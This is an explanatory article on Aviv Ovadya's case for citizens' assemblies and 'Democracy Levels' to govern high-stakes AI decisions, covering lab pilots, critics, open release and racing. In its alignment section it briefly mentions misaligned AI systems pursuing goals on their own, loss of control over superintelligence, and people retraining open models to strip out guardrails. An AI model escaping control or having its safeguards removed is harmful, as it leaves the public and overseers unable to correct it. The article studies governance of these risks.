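# Aviv Ovadya on who should make high-stakes decisions about AI

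## Who is Aviv Ovadya, and what does he mean by democratic control of AI?

Aviv Ovadya is a technologist who founded and runs the AI & Democracy Foundation, an American nonprofit. He works on who gets to make the largest decisions about artificial intelligence, such as which values a system follows by default or whether a company may release a model that could help someone build a weapon. Those decisions now fall mostly to frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Ovadya argues that the decisions affect society too much for the labs to make alone. He wants groups of ordinary people, picked by lottery and paid to study a question, to share in the decisions or take them over.

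### From misinformation to AI

Ovadya came to AI through his concern about misinformation. In mid-2016 he dropped the work he was doing because he thought something had gone badly wrong with the web. A few weeks before that year's US presidential election, he gave technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area a presentation titled "Infocalypse", as Warzel (2018) recounted for BuzzFeed News in *He Predicted the 2016 Fake News Crisis*. He argued that platforms' incentives favored propaganda because they earned money from clicks whether or not the information was accurate. His warning was largely ignored, according to Metro US's *The man who predicted the fake news crisis says something much worse is coming*.

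By 2018 he was chief technologist at the University of Michigan's Center for Social Media Responsibility and had begun to worry more about synthetic media (video, audio and images that software fabricates or alters). In 2019 he and the researcher Jess Whittlestone published a paper on how machine-learning researchers could release research on synthetic media while limiting its malicious use.

Ovadya's turn to democratic institutions became public in October 2021 with *Towards Platform Democracy* (2021), a working paper for Harvard's Belfer Center that he had circulated privately as a two-page note since the previous fall. Facebook, YouTube and similar platforms set rules on the speech of billions of people. In practice, he wrote, either chief executives or powerful governments make those rules, and often neither gains anything by serving the public. He proposed governing platforms democratically,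 which he called platform democracy. A company would keep its existing management but hand its most divisive policy questions to a representative group of the people those policies affect.

He soon applied the same idea to AI. He served on the "red team" that looked for faults in OpenAI's GPT-4, and in March 2023 he was publicly calling for more robust testing, according to the press list on Berkman Klein Center's *Aviv Ovadya* page. That October the *Journal of Democracy* published his essay *Reimagining Democracy for AI* (2023), which extended the argument from platforms to AI companies and called for a fund to speed up the necessary experiments. By then he was also a founder of the AI & Democracy Foundation.

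As of 2026, he is chief executive and a board member of the AI & Democracy Foundation. The foundation says its mission is to ensure that trustworthy democratic processes for decisions of this kind are "available and empowered when needed". Its work covers strategy (finding the gaps in existing democratic systems), capacity-building (developing processes to fill them) and adoption (persuading institutions to use those processes). It says its team has designed or led more than thirty intensive deliberations for governments and public utilities and has supported several frontier AI labs in pilots. The foundation therefore both advocates these processes and helps supply them, which matters when its staff judge how well they have worked.

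### What "democratizing AI" means

AI companies often use "democratize" to mean something other than democratic control. In February 2023, Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, was presenting his company as more democratic than OpenAI because anyone anywhere could use its image generator, while OpenAI served only certain countries. In Connie Loizos's TechCrunch article *Can ‘we the people’ keep AI in check?* (2023), Ovadya replied that since Mostaque claimed to be democratizing AI, it would be good to see some real democratic procedure for finding out what the public wants.

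A month later he and four co-authors developed the quip in *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023), which separates four meanings of the phrase: wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it, wider distribution of its profits, and wider influence over its governance. The first three widen access to AI or its profits, while the fourth concerns who decides and can conflict with the others. For example, an AI tool for discovering drugs would directly benefit a fairly small group of researchers, but other people could easily repurpose it to find new toxins. A public that understood this might vote to restrict the tool. That would be the democratic outcome even though it reduced access. On this view governance takes precedence, because open access is desirable only if the people it affects would choose it.

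"Democratizing AI" can still mean widening access to it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) described "democratized access to AI" as the best path forward, though the same sentence also mentioned AI that more people can "help shape". Ovadya works on this second idea, which is less developed.

### How a representative deliberation works

He favors a procedure from deliberative democracy, a family of methods in which people learn and reason about a question together before they decide. In a representative deliberation, such as a citizens' assembly, the best-known type, organizers choose the participants by sortition, a lottery designed to make the group resemble the population it represents. *Towards Platform Democracy* includes a worked example of the process, about political advertising on Facebook.

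The process would begin with Mark Zuckerberg giving an independent organization a fixed sum to run an assembly on which political ads Facebook should allow in the United States, and how advertisers may target them. He would also say in advance how Facebook will respond to the assembly's recommendations. He might commit Facebook to adopting every recommendation that wins more than, say, 70 percent of the assembly's vote, or to explaining in detail why it rejected any proposal that wins more than half.

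The organizers then invite every American user, and perhaps non-users whom the ads affect, to enter a pool. From it they draw about a hundred people who match the population demographically. People with spare time and an interest in politics are more likely to enter, so Ovadya would pay participants and cover costs such as childcare. This reduces self-selection but doesn't remove it.

The participants spend one to three weekends reading briefing materials and listening to politicians, company staff, campaigners and academics make their case. They can also ask to hear from others. They then spend at least one more weekend drafting and amending proposals in small groups with trained facilitators, and finish by voting on each proposal. The public can watch the hearings, but the small groups meet in private. The result goes back to Facebook, which must do what Zuckerberg promised. Ovadya estimated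 that the whole process could take less than three months.

In the 2023 essay, he wrote that such a body usually has 40 to 800 members, who often spend forty hours or more on the issue. These bodies are deliberately small. *Democracy as Approximation* (Ovadya, 2024) compares democratic methods by how they use people's attention. In an election, each voter gives a little attention to choosing representatives, who then have time to study the issues but must also raise money and win re-election. A referendum requires a little attention from everyone on every question, amid heavy campaigning. Open consultations attract those who care most, including businesses with a stake in the outcome. A lottery selects a few people who give the issue a great deal of attention and don't have to seek re-election. Ovadya acknowledges that this leaves nearly everyone else with no direct part in the decision.

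Elections and referendums also suit his purposes poorly because no electorate corresponds to the users of Facebook or ChatGPT. When Facebook put its own rules to a user vote in 2009, hardly anyone took part. Organizers can select people by lottery from any population they can reach, including one that crosses borders.

Ovadya's evidence that the method works comes mostly from governments, which have used it hundreds of times. His standard examples are Ireland on abortion, South Korea on nuclear power and France on climate policy. They show that ordinary people can handle a hard and divisive subject, but are weaker evidence that an assembly can settle one without other institutions. In Ireland, the assembly's recommendation went to parliament and then, in 2018, to a referendum. Ovadya presents assemblies as a complement to existing democratic systems.

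### What companies have tried

The first company pilot Ovadya describes in his own work was a deliberation on Twitter's policies, which he helped the company prepare. Elon Musk's acquisition of Twitter in 2022 stalled the pilot, and it never ran.

Meta went further, convening small groups in five countries between February and April 2022 to discuss what it should do about misleading climate content. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that worked on the pilots, found that the groups agreed on the top policy options and wanted Meta to act. It also found that participants' support for the process depended on Meta acting on what they said. It is hard to establish how far Ovadya prompted all this. In a June 2022 talk he said he had been working with large platforms to start pilots, but Meta traces its program to the citizens' assemblies that governments had used for years.

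In December 2022 Meta expanded the format to 32 countries and, by Ovadya's count, 19 languages, though the organizers at Stanford counted 23. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab* reports that more than 6,300 social media users spent a weekend discussing bullying and harassment in virtual reality, and above all how far a platform's owner should police private, members-only spaces. They discussed 56 policy proposals in small video groups moderated by software and questioned panels of experts. A control group of similar size answered the same questionnaires without deliberating.

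Participants' support for giving platform owners access to video from members-only spaces rose from 59 to 71 percent, and their support for making the creators of spaces with repeated bullying take a moderation course rose from 67 to 78 percent. But only 43 percent supported removing those spaces.

Meta credits the forum with a "direct role" in the launch of mute assist, a tool that automatically detects speech in the public worlds of its virtual-reality service. The tool only loosely matches the forum's central question, which was about private spaces, although participants also considered public ones. The format was also more limited than the one Ovadya describes. The forum lasted a weekend, and participants rated proposals that others had written, whereas a citizens' assembly usually drafts its own. Ovadya called it a valuable first step but "far from perfect", including in its democratic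 credentials.

Meta has since applied the method to AI. Its own overview, which it updated in March 2026, lists these forums:

| Date | Subject | Countries | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Climate misinformation | Brazil, France, India, Nigeria, United States | 257 |
| December 2022 | Bullying and harassment in the metaverse | 32 countries | 6,488 |
| October 2023 | Principles for how generative AI engages with users | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 |
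| October 2024 | How AI agents, which carry out tasks for users, should interact with them | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 |
| November 2025 | How people should use AI agents, and where they find value in them | India, United States | 503 |

Each forum since the metaverse one has been smaller than the last. A few hundred people can represent a country reasonably well, but a forum in two countries cannot represent users worldwide, which was the goal in 2022.

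OpenAI began in 2023 by funding ten outside teams to design democratic processes that it might use to govern its models. Ovadya disclosed in his essay that he advised the program, and he also co-authored a paper with one of the teams. For that project, Konya, Schirch and colleagues asked members of the US public what rules an AI assistant should follow on medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. They used GPT-4 to turn the points of agreement into draft policy clauses, which experts and the public revised before a final vote. OpenAI treated the ten projects as research, and in early 2024 it announced a team called Collective Alignment to build on them.

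Anthropic's experiment that year, Collective Constitutional AI, went as far as training a model. Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about a thousand American adults to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals online. Anthropic trained a small research model on the resulting list and compared it with a model trained on the company's own principles. The two had similar abilities, but the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias. Anthropic kept its own list for its commercial models, though it later added a principle on disability that came out of the experiment. The participants voted on statements but did not meet to discuss them, so the process involved little deliberation.

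The same is true of the largest recent effort at OpenAI, which concerned its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), researchers recruited about a thousand people in 19 countries, all able to read English. Each participant saw between five and twenty prompts on contentious topics, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. A separate AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. The two rankings agreed about 80 percent of the time. Most disagreements involved political speech, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

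OpenAI's researchers turned the disagreements into proposed amendments. Internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest, so the company kept the final say, as it had in every earlier pilot. The participants never saw the final proposals. They had also judged each answer in isolation, without weighing erotica against children's safety, for example. OpenAI listed both points among the study's limitations and wrote that more consequential changes would need more deliberation and expert input. In its March 2026 post, OpenAI said it was still investing in the approach.

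## Can AI labs legitimately make high-stakes decisions alone?

Ovadya does not think it is always wrong for a company to keep the final say, and he has drawn no fixed line between the decisions a company may make alone and those it may not. His fullest answer comes from a paper he wrote with thirteen co-authors for a leading machine-learning conference, *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025). They deliberately leave open which decisions must be democratic. They do think there is a stronger moral case for giving up power when:

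- the decision brings costs or benefits to third parties that the company itself doesn't bear;
- the people it affects cannot easily or reasonably opt out;
- the effects are large enough to make up for the cost of a democratic process.

A chatbot's default tone would probably fail this test, since a user who dislikes it can usually change it. Releasing a model that could help someone build a weapon would pass, because the victims might never have used the model. The authors' own examples for AI companies include the safety thresholds a model must meet before release, major changes to models that many people depend on economically or emotionally, and the structures and incentives that influential labs adopt for themselves. Regulators face similar choices, such as whether AI agents can be legal persons.

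This position is cautious, since a lab could accept that all three conditions hold and still argue that it has better reasons to decide alone. The foundation goes further in its page *What do you mean by democracy?* (2026), which says that some decisions "should not be made unilaterally" because of the risks they pose to society. The page doesn't list these decisions, but the foundation's *Frequently asked questions* single out those that could help powerful actors overcome checks on their power, and those where such actors have little incentive to take necessary collective action.

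The foundation wants labs to eventually make "irrevocable governance commitments", according to *Who do you work with and how do you work with them?*. A lab would promise to involve the public in certain high-stakes decisions and could not later back out. Today's pilots are voluntary, so they last only as long as a company's leaders want them. The foundation's wording doesn't specify how much influence the public would get, and a lab that had only promised to consult people could still ignore what they said.

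Ovadya and colleagues argue that labs should accept democratic decisions partly on principle, because such decisions make power more legitimate, treat people as equals and draw on knowledge that a small group lacks. They also argue that labs would benefit. A democratic process can break a deadlock inside a company, and they expect it to cost much less than complying with regulation after the fact, being broken up or losing the public's trust. They give arguments for this cost comparison but don't measure it.

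### The Democracy Levels

A lab can share a decision without handing it over completely. To describe the steps in between, the paper sets out six Democracy Levels, modeled on the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars. They track how much power has passed from a unilateral authority (a person or body that can decide within its domain without anyone else's approval) to a democratic system. The authors illustrate them with rules on how AI systems may persuade people:

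| Level | Who makes the rules on AI persuasion |
|---|---|
| L0 | The company writes them. |
| L1 | A democratic process makes recommendations. The company interprets them and writes the rules. |
| L2 | The process writes rules that are ready to use. The company adopts them unless it amends or vetoes them by a procedure or criteria it fixed beforehand. |
| L3 | The process writes the rules and the company has no veto. The only way out is for a pre-established procedure to find them infeasible. |
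| L4 | The company commits in advance to start a binding process whenever a certain condition is met, such as the planned deployment of a model. |
| L5 | Democratic bodies, with checks and balances between them, also decide when such processes start and how they run. |

The largest jump is from L2 to L3, where the decision becomes binding. But even at L3 the company chooses whether to ask the public anything, and what to ask. It loses control over the timing at L4 and over the design of the process at L5.

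One company can be at different levels for different decisions. It might release models under L2 and write the rules for their behavior under L4. It can also limit a transfer of power, for example by making a decision binding for only two years. The authors provide a list of questions to help an organization choose a level. Great uncertainty, weak outside oversight and significant effects on the public are reasons to choose a higher level, while emergencies and clear existing law are reasons to choose a lower one.

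### An illustration: limits on superintelligence

A recent OpenAI proposal shows what the levels would mean for a much larger decision. On November 30, 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls on AI labs to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and to pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman said that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs complied, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

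Ovadya does not appear to have commented on the proposal, so applying his levels to it is only an illustration. All three conditions seem to hold. Losing control of such a system would harm people who never used it, nobody could opt out, and the stakes would far exceed the cost of an assembly.

At L0 the labs would settle the limits among themselves. At L1 they would ask an assembly how much risk people are willing to accept, then set the limits as they saw fit. At L2 the assembly would write the limits, but the labs could veto them through a procedure they had published beforehand. At L3 the labs would have no veto. At L4, a lab that approached a limit would automatically trigger a new binding process on whether to raise it. At L5 democratic bodies would also decide how often to review the limits and who takes part.

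Constantin reports no mechanism by which society would make its decision, so the proposal is at L0 for now. OpenAI was in a similar position in 2023, when its leaders wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world's people should decide democratically what limits AI systems have and how they behave by default. They added that they didn't yet know how to design a mechanism for this.

The levels describe an authority giving away power it holds, but no single lab has the power to limit the others. Handing over this decision would first require an agreement among the labs, or a government that could impose one.

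The other difficulty is that the question is partly technical. OpenAI wants to measure capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and few members of the public could judge whether that is a good measure. The foundation argues in *AI is a complex, technical policy area. Shouldn't experts make the decisions?* that deliberations mostly concern values and politics, although it concedes that nobody can separate these completely from technical matters. On that view, experts would explain what a model with a given score might do, and the assembly would decide how much risk to accept. But the assembly would then depend on the companies it was supposed to restrain, because many of the people who know most about the models work for the labs.

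### Why a poor process should not bind anyone

This kind of dependence is one reason Ovadya doesn't want companies to rush to the higher levels. At L1 a company can ignore a bad recommendation, but at L3 it has to carry it out, even if the participants were badly informed, unrepresentative or manipulated. Ovadya and colleagues expect a backlash against processes that have more power than their quality justifies, so they pair the levels with three groups of quality tests.

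The tests of process quality apply to the deliberation itself. The participants should represent the population, know the important facts and have time to reason about them. Their decision should be specific enough to carry out. Outsiders should be able to understand and verify how they reached it, and the process should withstand manipulation.

To delegate a decision, the company should give the participants the information they need, build the results into its operations and commit itself to following them. It also needs a technical or legal way to bind itself, since otherwise the next chief executive could drop the commitment.

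Under the tests of trust, the public should know about the process, be willing to take part, and accept it as legitimate. Outside watchdogs should also be strong enough to hold the company to its promises.

To apply these tests, an assessor answers a set of questions and then judges how much power the process can be trusted with in that setting. The foundation asks only that a process be "good enough" for current needs and in comparison with existing methods. That is a fair standard, because the usual alternative is a few executives deciding in private, which would fail several of the tests. But because the tests have no pass mark, a company that did not want to give up power could keep concluding that its process wasn't ready. The authors hope advocacy groups will use the tests too, though companies don't have to accept those groups' conclusions.

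The company pilots rank low on this scale. The authors describe Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI as arguably a move from L0 to L1, since the public's principles informed the company's work. It could have reached L2 if Anthropic had set rules in advance for editing the principles and for accepting or rejecting them, and L3 if it had committed to adopting them. Meta's forums are also at L1. OpenAI's 2025 exercise on its Model Spec would presumably be at L1 too, since the company's reviewers chose which amendments to adopt.

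The highest score goes to Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on individual posts. Its rulings on those posts are binding and it makes them regularly, so the authors put it at L4. Its broader advice on policy isn't binding and is only at L1. But Meta did not design the board to represent the public, so it has real power without much claim to be democratic. The forums have the opposite problem. (Two of the paper's fourteen authors worked at Meta's AI research lab.)

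### Users, governments and shareholders

One alternative is to let users choose for themselves. Ovadya and his co-authors agree that individuals should ideally make most decisions about how they use AI. They make exceptions for choices that greatly affect other people or society, and for cases where people's immediate choices differ from what they would want on reflection. They add that switching between AI systems is often hard, especially when a company has built one into a device.

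The exception for effects on others is convincing, and most libertarians would accept it. The exception for reflection is more troubling because it could let an assembly overrule what adults choose for their own use. The obvious remedy for the difficulty of switching is to make switching easier.

Others would leave these decisions to governments because companies have dealt poorly with the social problems they cause. The authors reply that government action is crucial but not enough. Companies know more about their systems than regulators do and can act faster, AI crosses borders, and some governments are themselves undemocratic. Companies could also test new democratic processes that governments later adopt.

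This makes a good case for experimenting inside companies, but it doesn't show that companies will give up power when it matters. The foundation itself says in *About* that politicians and corporations both lack the incentive to make the necessary decisions and would have to give up "the possibility of immense power". A law could at least compel a reluctant company. The foundation also calls governments "natural homes" for deliberation on AI, so it disagrees with these critics mainly about what to do before governments act.

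The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich also looks to government, but doubts that more participation is the right remedy. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* quotes him as calling it expensive and "morally myopic". He would rather make existing administrative and executive processes more democratic. Ovadya's levels apply to regulators too, so the two ideas are compatible. But Himmelreich's point about expense is a reason to take the third condition seriously and save assemblies for the few decisions worth the cost.

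One objection is that if pursuing profit for shareholders benefits society, a company that gives power to an assembly may do harm. Ovadya and colleagues reply that profit serves society only when companies bear the costs they impose on others, which usually takes effective government action. They also consider shareholder pressure too slow and blunt for a technology that changes as quickly as AI, and they expect trust to become more valuable to shareholders as AI's influence grows.

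The first part of this reply is sound. The appeal to trust is weaker, because it gives a company a reason to share power only when doing so benefits the company. A company that followed it would hand over the questions that draw criticism and keep the profitable ones.

### Legitimacy without power

Critics of the pilots say this is already happening. In Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, the political scientist Henry Farrell looks back at OpenAI's 2023 call for democratic experiments. OpenAI wanted the public's help with awkward questions, such as how a chatbot should treat public figures, and did not intend the results to be binding. It did not offer the public a say in who decides on new releases or who gets the money. Farrell thinks that many people in the field are sincere, but that companies can use these exercises to gain legitimacy without becoming more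 accountable.

Farrell also objects to the assemblies themselves. A group chosen by lottery may show what the public would think if it studied a question, but the public never authorized the group to act for it. Citizens who dislike the result have nobody to vote out, and the group may have disbanded before they hear about it.

Farrell and Han (2025) develop this criticism in *AI and Democratic Publics* and cite Ovadya's work among the literature they challenge. They argue that combining lotteries with deliberation promises "democracy without politics". Real democracy, in their view, depends on lasting groups such as parties, movements and civic associations, which compete for power and learn to compromise because they know they will meet again. They say President Macron's assemblies in France appear to have failed, whereas Ovadya cites France as one of his standard examples.

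Their own example is the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys in the United States. Doctors, scientists, patients and donors' families argued over it for a decade before reaching a compromise that most of them could accept. That process may well have produced a more durable settlement than a few weekends in an assembly would have, but a lab deciding whether to release a model cannot wait ten years.

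Claudia Chwalisz, an ally of Ovadya, shares some of these doubts. She founded DemocracyNext, a nonprofit that promotes citizens' assemblies and runs a network on deliberation and technology with Ovadya's foundation. In a speech reported in DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, she complained that the labs still set the agenda and that the public's input remains advisory. She asked whether processes commissioned by the organizations they are meant to govern could ever be genuine oversight, or whether they were "sophisticated forms of legitimacy-seeking". She still regards the pilots as important building blocks.

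Ovadya and his co-authors had anticipated part of this. They want the levels to reveal when organizations claim to be more democratic than they are, and a company that boasts about an L1 forum can now expect to be told that it has given up no power. Their examples of decisions to share also include release thresholds, which Farrell says the labs won't open to discussion. But their advice to companies partly supports Farrell's suspicion. It includes asking whether a process offers "an opportunity for decreased criticism or consequences".

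The levels offer a solution to the labs' control of the agenda, but only at L4 and L5, which no representative process at an AI company has reached. They do less to answer the complaint that nobody authorized the assembly. The authors agree that democracy involves more than collective decisions, and they test whether the public accepts a process and whether watchdogs can monitor it. But none of this lets citizens remove the people who made the decisions. That hardly matters while an assembly only gives advice, but it would matter a great deal if its decisions were binding.

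### Should AI follow the majority?

The writer Andy Masley worries instead that people who call for "democratic" AI often confuse two kinds of democracy. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, he contrasts pluralist democracy, which lets people with very different values live together, with "homogenizing" democracy, which imposes the majority's values on everyone. If a town that is 80 percent Catholic could vote on every new building, its Muslims might never get a mosque. Masley sees the same danger in demands that AI models reflect majority opinion. More Americans view Jefferson Davis, the president of the Confederacy, favorably than unfavorably, and Masley is glad that the leading chatbots don't reflect that opinion. He would prefer communities with different values to have their own models.

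Masley doesn't mention Ovadya, but they agree about the largest decisions. Masley thinks citizens have a right to democratic control over the spread of extremely powerful weapons and the concentration of power in AI companies. They are more likely to disagree about who should decide a chatbot's values. Ovadya could answer that members of an assembly, unlike people answering an opinion poll, study a question before they vote. But study doesn't guarantee that they will respect minorities, and the quality tests for whether a process represents the population don't check that its decisions protect people who are outvoted. The condition about opting out is a better safeguard. If people can easily choose a model with other values, the case for having an assembly decide a chatbot's values is much weaker.

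## How does he connect democracy to alignment, catastrophic risk and racing?

In *Reimagining Democracy for AI*, Ovadya describes two ways AI could go badly wrong. Under "autocratic centralization", a few powerful companies or authoritarian states control extremely powerful systems and answer to nobody. Under "ungovernable decentralization", everyone has unrestricted access to those systems, and someone uses them to do massive, irreversible harm. Restricting access to prevent that harm concentrates power, while opening access to avoid that concentration makes the harm more likely.

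His third path combines "democratic centralization" with "democratic decentralization". He doesn't define these terms closely, but he seems to mean that some systems would stay under publicly governed central control, while others would spread freely within limits set by the public.

In 2023, the dangers Ovadya named included AI-assisted biological attacks by nonstate actors, mass surveillance by autocracies, and misaligned systems. He thought misaligned systems would become riskier as AI moved from narrow tasks to pursuing complex goals on its own. In 2025, he and his colleagues added gradual disempowerment, in which most people slowly lose influence. They worry that if companies built around AI come to dominate the economy, voters and customers will have little power over them.

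Ovadya doesn't appear to have published a probability for any of this. The closest he comes is the title of a 2023 piece he wrote for a research center at Elon University, *Reinventing democracies’ infrastructures can cut the likelihood of dystopia by 85%*. The 85% is a relative reduction, so it could mean a fall from 40 percent to 6 or from 2 percent to 0.3. He gives no dates either, and the AI & Democracy Foundation says only that better ways of making decisions must arrive "before it is too late". Dates matter to his case because institutions that take ten years to build would not help with a danger that arrives in three.

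### Which part of alignment the public can decide

Ovadya defines alignment as ensuring that an AI system operates according to a set of principles. Engineers have to design and train the system to follow these principles, including common-sense ones that nobody wrote down. Someone also has to choose the principles and decide what happens when they conflict. A representative deliberation can help with the choice, but it can't ensure that the system follows them. If the engineering fails, a system with democratically chosen principles could be as dangerous as any other.

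Users can make some of these choices themselves, but every system also has default values, some of which may have to override the user to prevent severe harm. Ovadya suggests that a company, or several together, could convene an assembly every quarter to update the "constitution" that guides their models.

Engineering is hard to separate from the choice of values in practice. An engineer who uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, is already choosing whose values count. In this method, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model toward the ones they prefer. Ovadya and colleagues point out that these people are often highly unrepresentative of the model's users, and that the standard versions of the method treat their judgments as if they all came from one person.

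The AI researcher David Krueger shows in *Sociotechnical AI safety* why good engineering might not be enough. If engineers make AI that reliably obeys its developers, power becomes extremely concentrated. If it obeys its users instead, the result may look "a little bit like anarchy", though Krueger thinks society might adapt if the change came smoothly enough. These outcomes are close to Ovadya's two bad futures.

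Ovadya also questions whether developers would use alignment techniques at all. In his Effective Altruism Forum post *Assuming misaligned AI is a risk, is technical AI alignment enough*, he draws on his work on synthetic media. He writes that for a few years, all the major organizations and most of the relevant research groups cooperated to limit the harm from synthetic media. Then newcomers such as EleutherAI and Stability AI supplied the capabilities that the others had held back, partly because people had good uses for them. He asks what would stop the same thing from happening with AI safety.

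He tentatively suggested that technical alignment first requires "societal alignment", meaning changes to the incentives (profit, power and attention) that reward people for breaking ranks. He posed this as a question and asked readers what he was missing.

Ovadya's argument leaves out that safety work sometimes gives a company a commercial advantage. A company that withholds a voice-cloning tool gives up a product, but an assistant that reliably follows instructions is a better product, so competition will spread some alignment techniques without outside pressure. His worry applies better to precautions that slow a company down or make its systems less capable, such as delaying a release until testing is complete.

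### Open release

Ovadya had already written about why such cooperation breaks down. In *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) describe the stages between a new capability and serious harm. Malicious actors have to learn that the capability exists, find a way to deploy it, and benefit enough to continue. Voice cloning is of little use to a scammer who can't run the software, but a free app removes that obstacle. They call this progression an "access ratchet", because access generally can't be taken back once people have it. They also identify a "defector problem": if some researchers agree not to publish, others can ignore the agreement and gain an advantage.

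They took no position on when to withhold research, but they wanted labs to see more options than publishing everything or nothing. A lab might describe a method without releasing the trained model, wait to publish until defenses are ready, or give access only to people it has vetted.

In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) warned that secrecy could itself do harm by giving a few wealthy research groups and nations disproportionate control over AI. They wanted established institutions to govern publication decisions, so that labs couldn't use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances for themselves. The 2023 essay addresses the same dilemma. The main difference is that the 2019 paper modeled these institutions on the expert bodies that oversee biosafety and computer security, and gave ordinary citizens no particular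 role.

By 2023 he treated the open release of AI models as a global problem. He acknowledged that open models reduce corporate control and make research easier. But people had already retrained some of the most powerful open models to remove their guardrails, and nobody can "unrelease" a model, so a single developer could irreversibly affect the planet. He reported the argument for a global ban on developing or openly distributing certain systems, but didn't endorse it.

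An assembly could advise a lab on whether to release a model, or a government on whether to seek a ban, but it could not stop a developer elsewhere who had not agreed to any limits.

Ovadya has also looked for ways to prepare society for capabilities that spread anyway. In March 2023, he proposed "violet teaming" in WIRED. Testers would look for ways a model could damage an institution or a public good, then use the same model to help build defenses. He discussed GPT-4's testing with McCarty Carino the same month in *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says*.

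### Global agreements

If one developer can put everyone at risk, some rules have to be global. Ovadya gives the example of requiring developers to train AI systems not to help make chemical or biological weapons. He warns against overreach and would reserve global agreements for issues that significantly affect everyone. In his forum comments, he showed interest in this kind of "partial global governance", which he thought was particularly relevant to existential risks.

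*Global Mini-public on AI Policy and Cooperation*, Ovadya's entry in a philanthropic fund's competition for project ideas, proposed an organization that would regularly convene a small representative group of people from around the world, perhaps once a year, to make recommendations on AI. He hoped to involve leading academic journals, and possibly the United Nations and major companies. Similar projects existed on gene editing and climate change, but he described them as essentially pilots, held back by lack of money.

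In the essay, these assemblies have a supporting role in diplomacy. Governments struggle to agree partly because they have no process they all trust for weighing conflicting ethical claims, and a global assembly might provide one. Governments would still have to adopt and enforce its recommendations.

### Could democratic processes slow a race?

In 2023, Ovadya explained racing mostly as a result of disagreement about values. Companies and governments each want the most powerful systems to follow their own values, and he expected their rush to weaken critical safety guardrails. If all sides accepted a process for choosing values, each would have less to fear from another's success.

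Ovadya and colleagues take this further. They believe that democracy is an "asymmetric enabler", which helps good actors more than bad ones, and they list six ways it might reduce the risks of racing. They do so in a single sentence, with no evidence from an actual race. The six might work roughly like this:

- **Signaling benign intent:** a lab that lets the public decide shows its rivals that it isn't planning to exploit their restraint.
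- **Demonstrating Pareto optimality:** a deal is Pareto optimal if no other deal would make one side better off without making another worse off. Showing this could persuade labs to stop holding out for better terms.
- **Surfacing common ground:** participants may find limits that people on all sides can accept.
- **Institutionalizing conflict:** a lab that loses an argument can raise it again at the next assembly instead of abandoning the agreement.
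- **Guaranteeing process:** if labs know how and when the limits can change, they have less reason to fear a sudden reversal.
- **Providing accountability:** when the public has asked for restraint, everyone can see that a lab is defying it by racing.

Two simple games help to show when this might be enough. They are an illustration with invented payoffs and don't come from Ovadya's work. Two labs each choose whether to race or hold back, and higher numbers are better:

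| | Both hold back | Both race | Only one races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance game | 4 each | 2 each | Racer 3, rival 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 each | 2 each | Racer 5, rival 0 |

In the assurance game, a lab that expects its rival to hold back should do the same, because it then gets 4 instead of 3. If it expects its rival to race, it should race too, because it then gets 2 instead of 0. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better only when *p* is greater than two-thirds. Two labs that both prefer mutual restraint could end up racing because each is only 60 percent sure that the other will hold back.

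Trust can solve this problem without any threat of punishment, because both labs would hold back if each one's confidence that the other will do so rose from 60 to 70 percent. Signals of intent and guarantees about process could both raise that confidence. But a promise alone is weak evidence, since a lab that plans to race also benefits if its rival holds back (a payoff of 3 rather than 2) and so has good reason to make the same promise. Giving an assembly a binding decision over releases would be more convincing, and an advisory forum would be much weaker evidence than that.

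In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab does better by racing whatever its rival does. Even if it is certain the rival will hold back, it gets a payoff of 5 by racing and 4 by holding back, so trusting the rival more gives it no reason to hold back.

A penalty for racing can change the outcome. A penalty between 1 and 2 leaves a lone racer with less than 4 and returns the labs to an assurance game, where trust matters. If the penalty is greater than 2, holding back is better whatever the rival does. If inspectors catch only half of the labs that race, the penalty must be twice as large to have the same effect.

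Of the six mechanisms, accountability comes closest to such a penalty, because a lab that defies the public may lose customers, staff or political support. This might be enough when the gain from racing is small, but probably not if a lab expected to win a decisive lead. The other five could help labs and governments agree on enforcement but couldn't replace it.

The labs' beliefs about the danger partly determine which game they are playing. If a lab thinks it might lose control of what it builds, winning the race is worth less to it, and the situation looks more like an assurance game. A deliberation could bring out evidence of this risk, but it would have to persuade the labs' leaders as well as its own participants. Real races also have more than two competitors. In Ovadya's synthetic-media example, the established organizations trusted one another well enough, but newcomers broke the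 arrangement.

### Are assemblies too slow?

A national assembly that takes nearly three months can set a policy but is too slow for an emergency, and a global assembly would take longer. Ovadya's 2023 essay suggests convening assemblies on a regular schedule and choosing the question just before each one starts, which would remove the delay in setting one up. Ovadya and colleagues add that a standing process can respond to predictable urgent situations in ways specified beforehand.

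It makes sense for an assembly to decide in advance what officials or companies may do in an emergency, and to review afterwards whether they followed those rules. The rules would still have to cover dangers that nobody foresaw.

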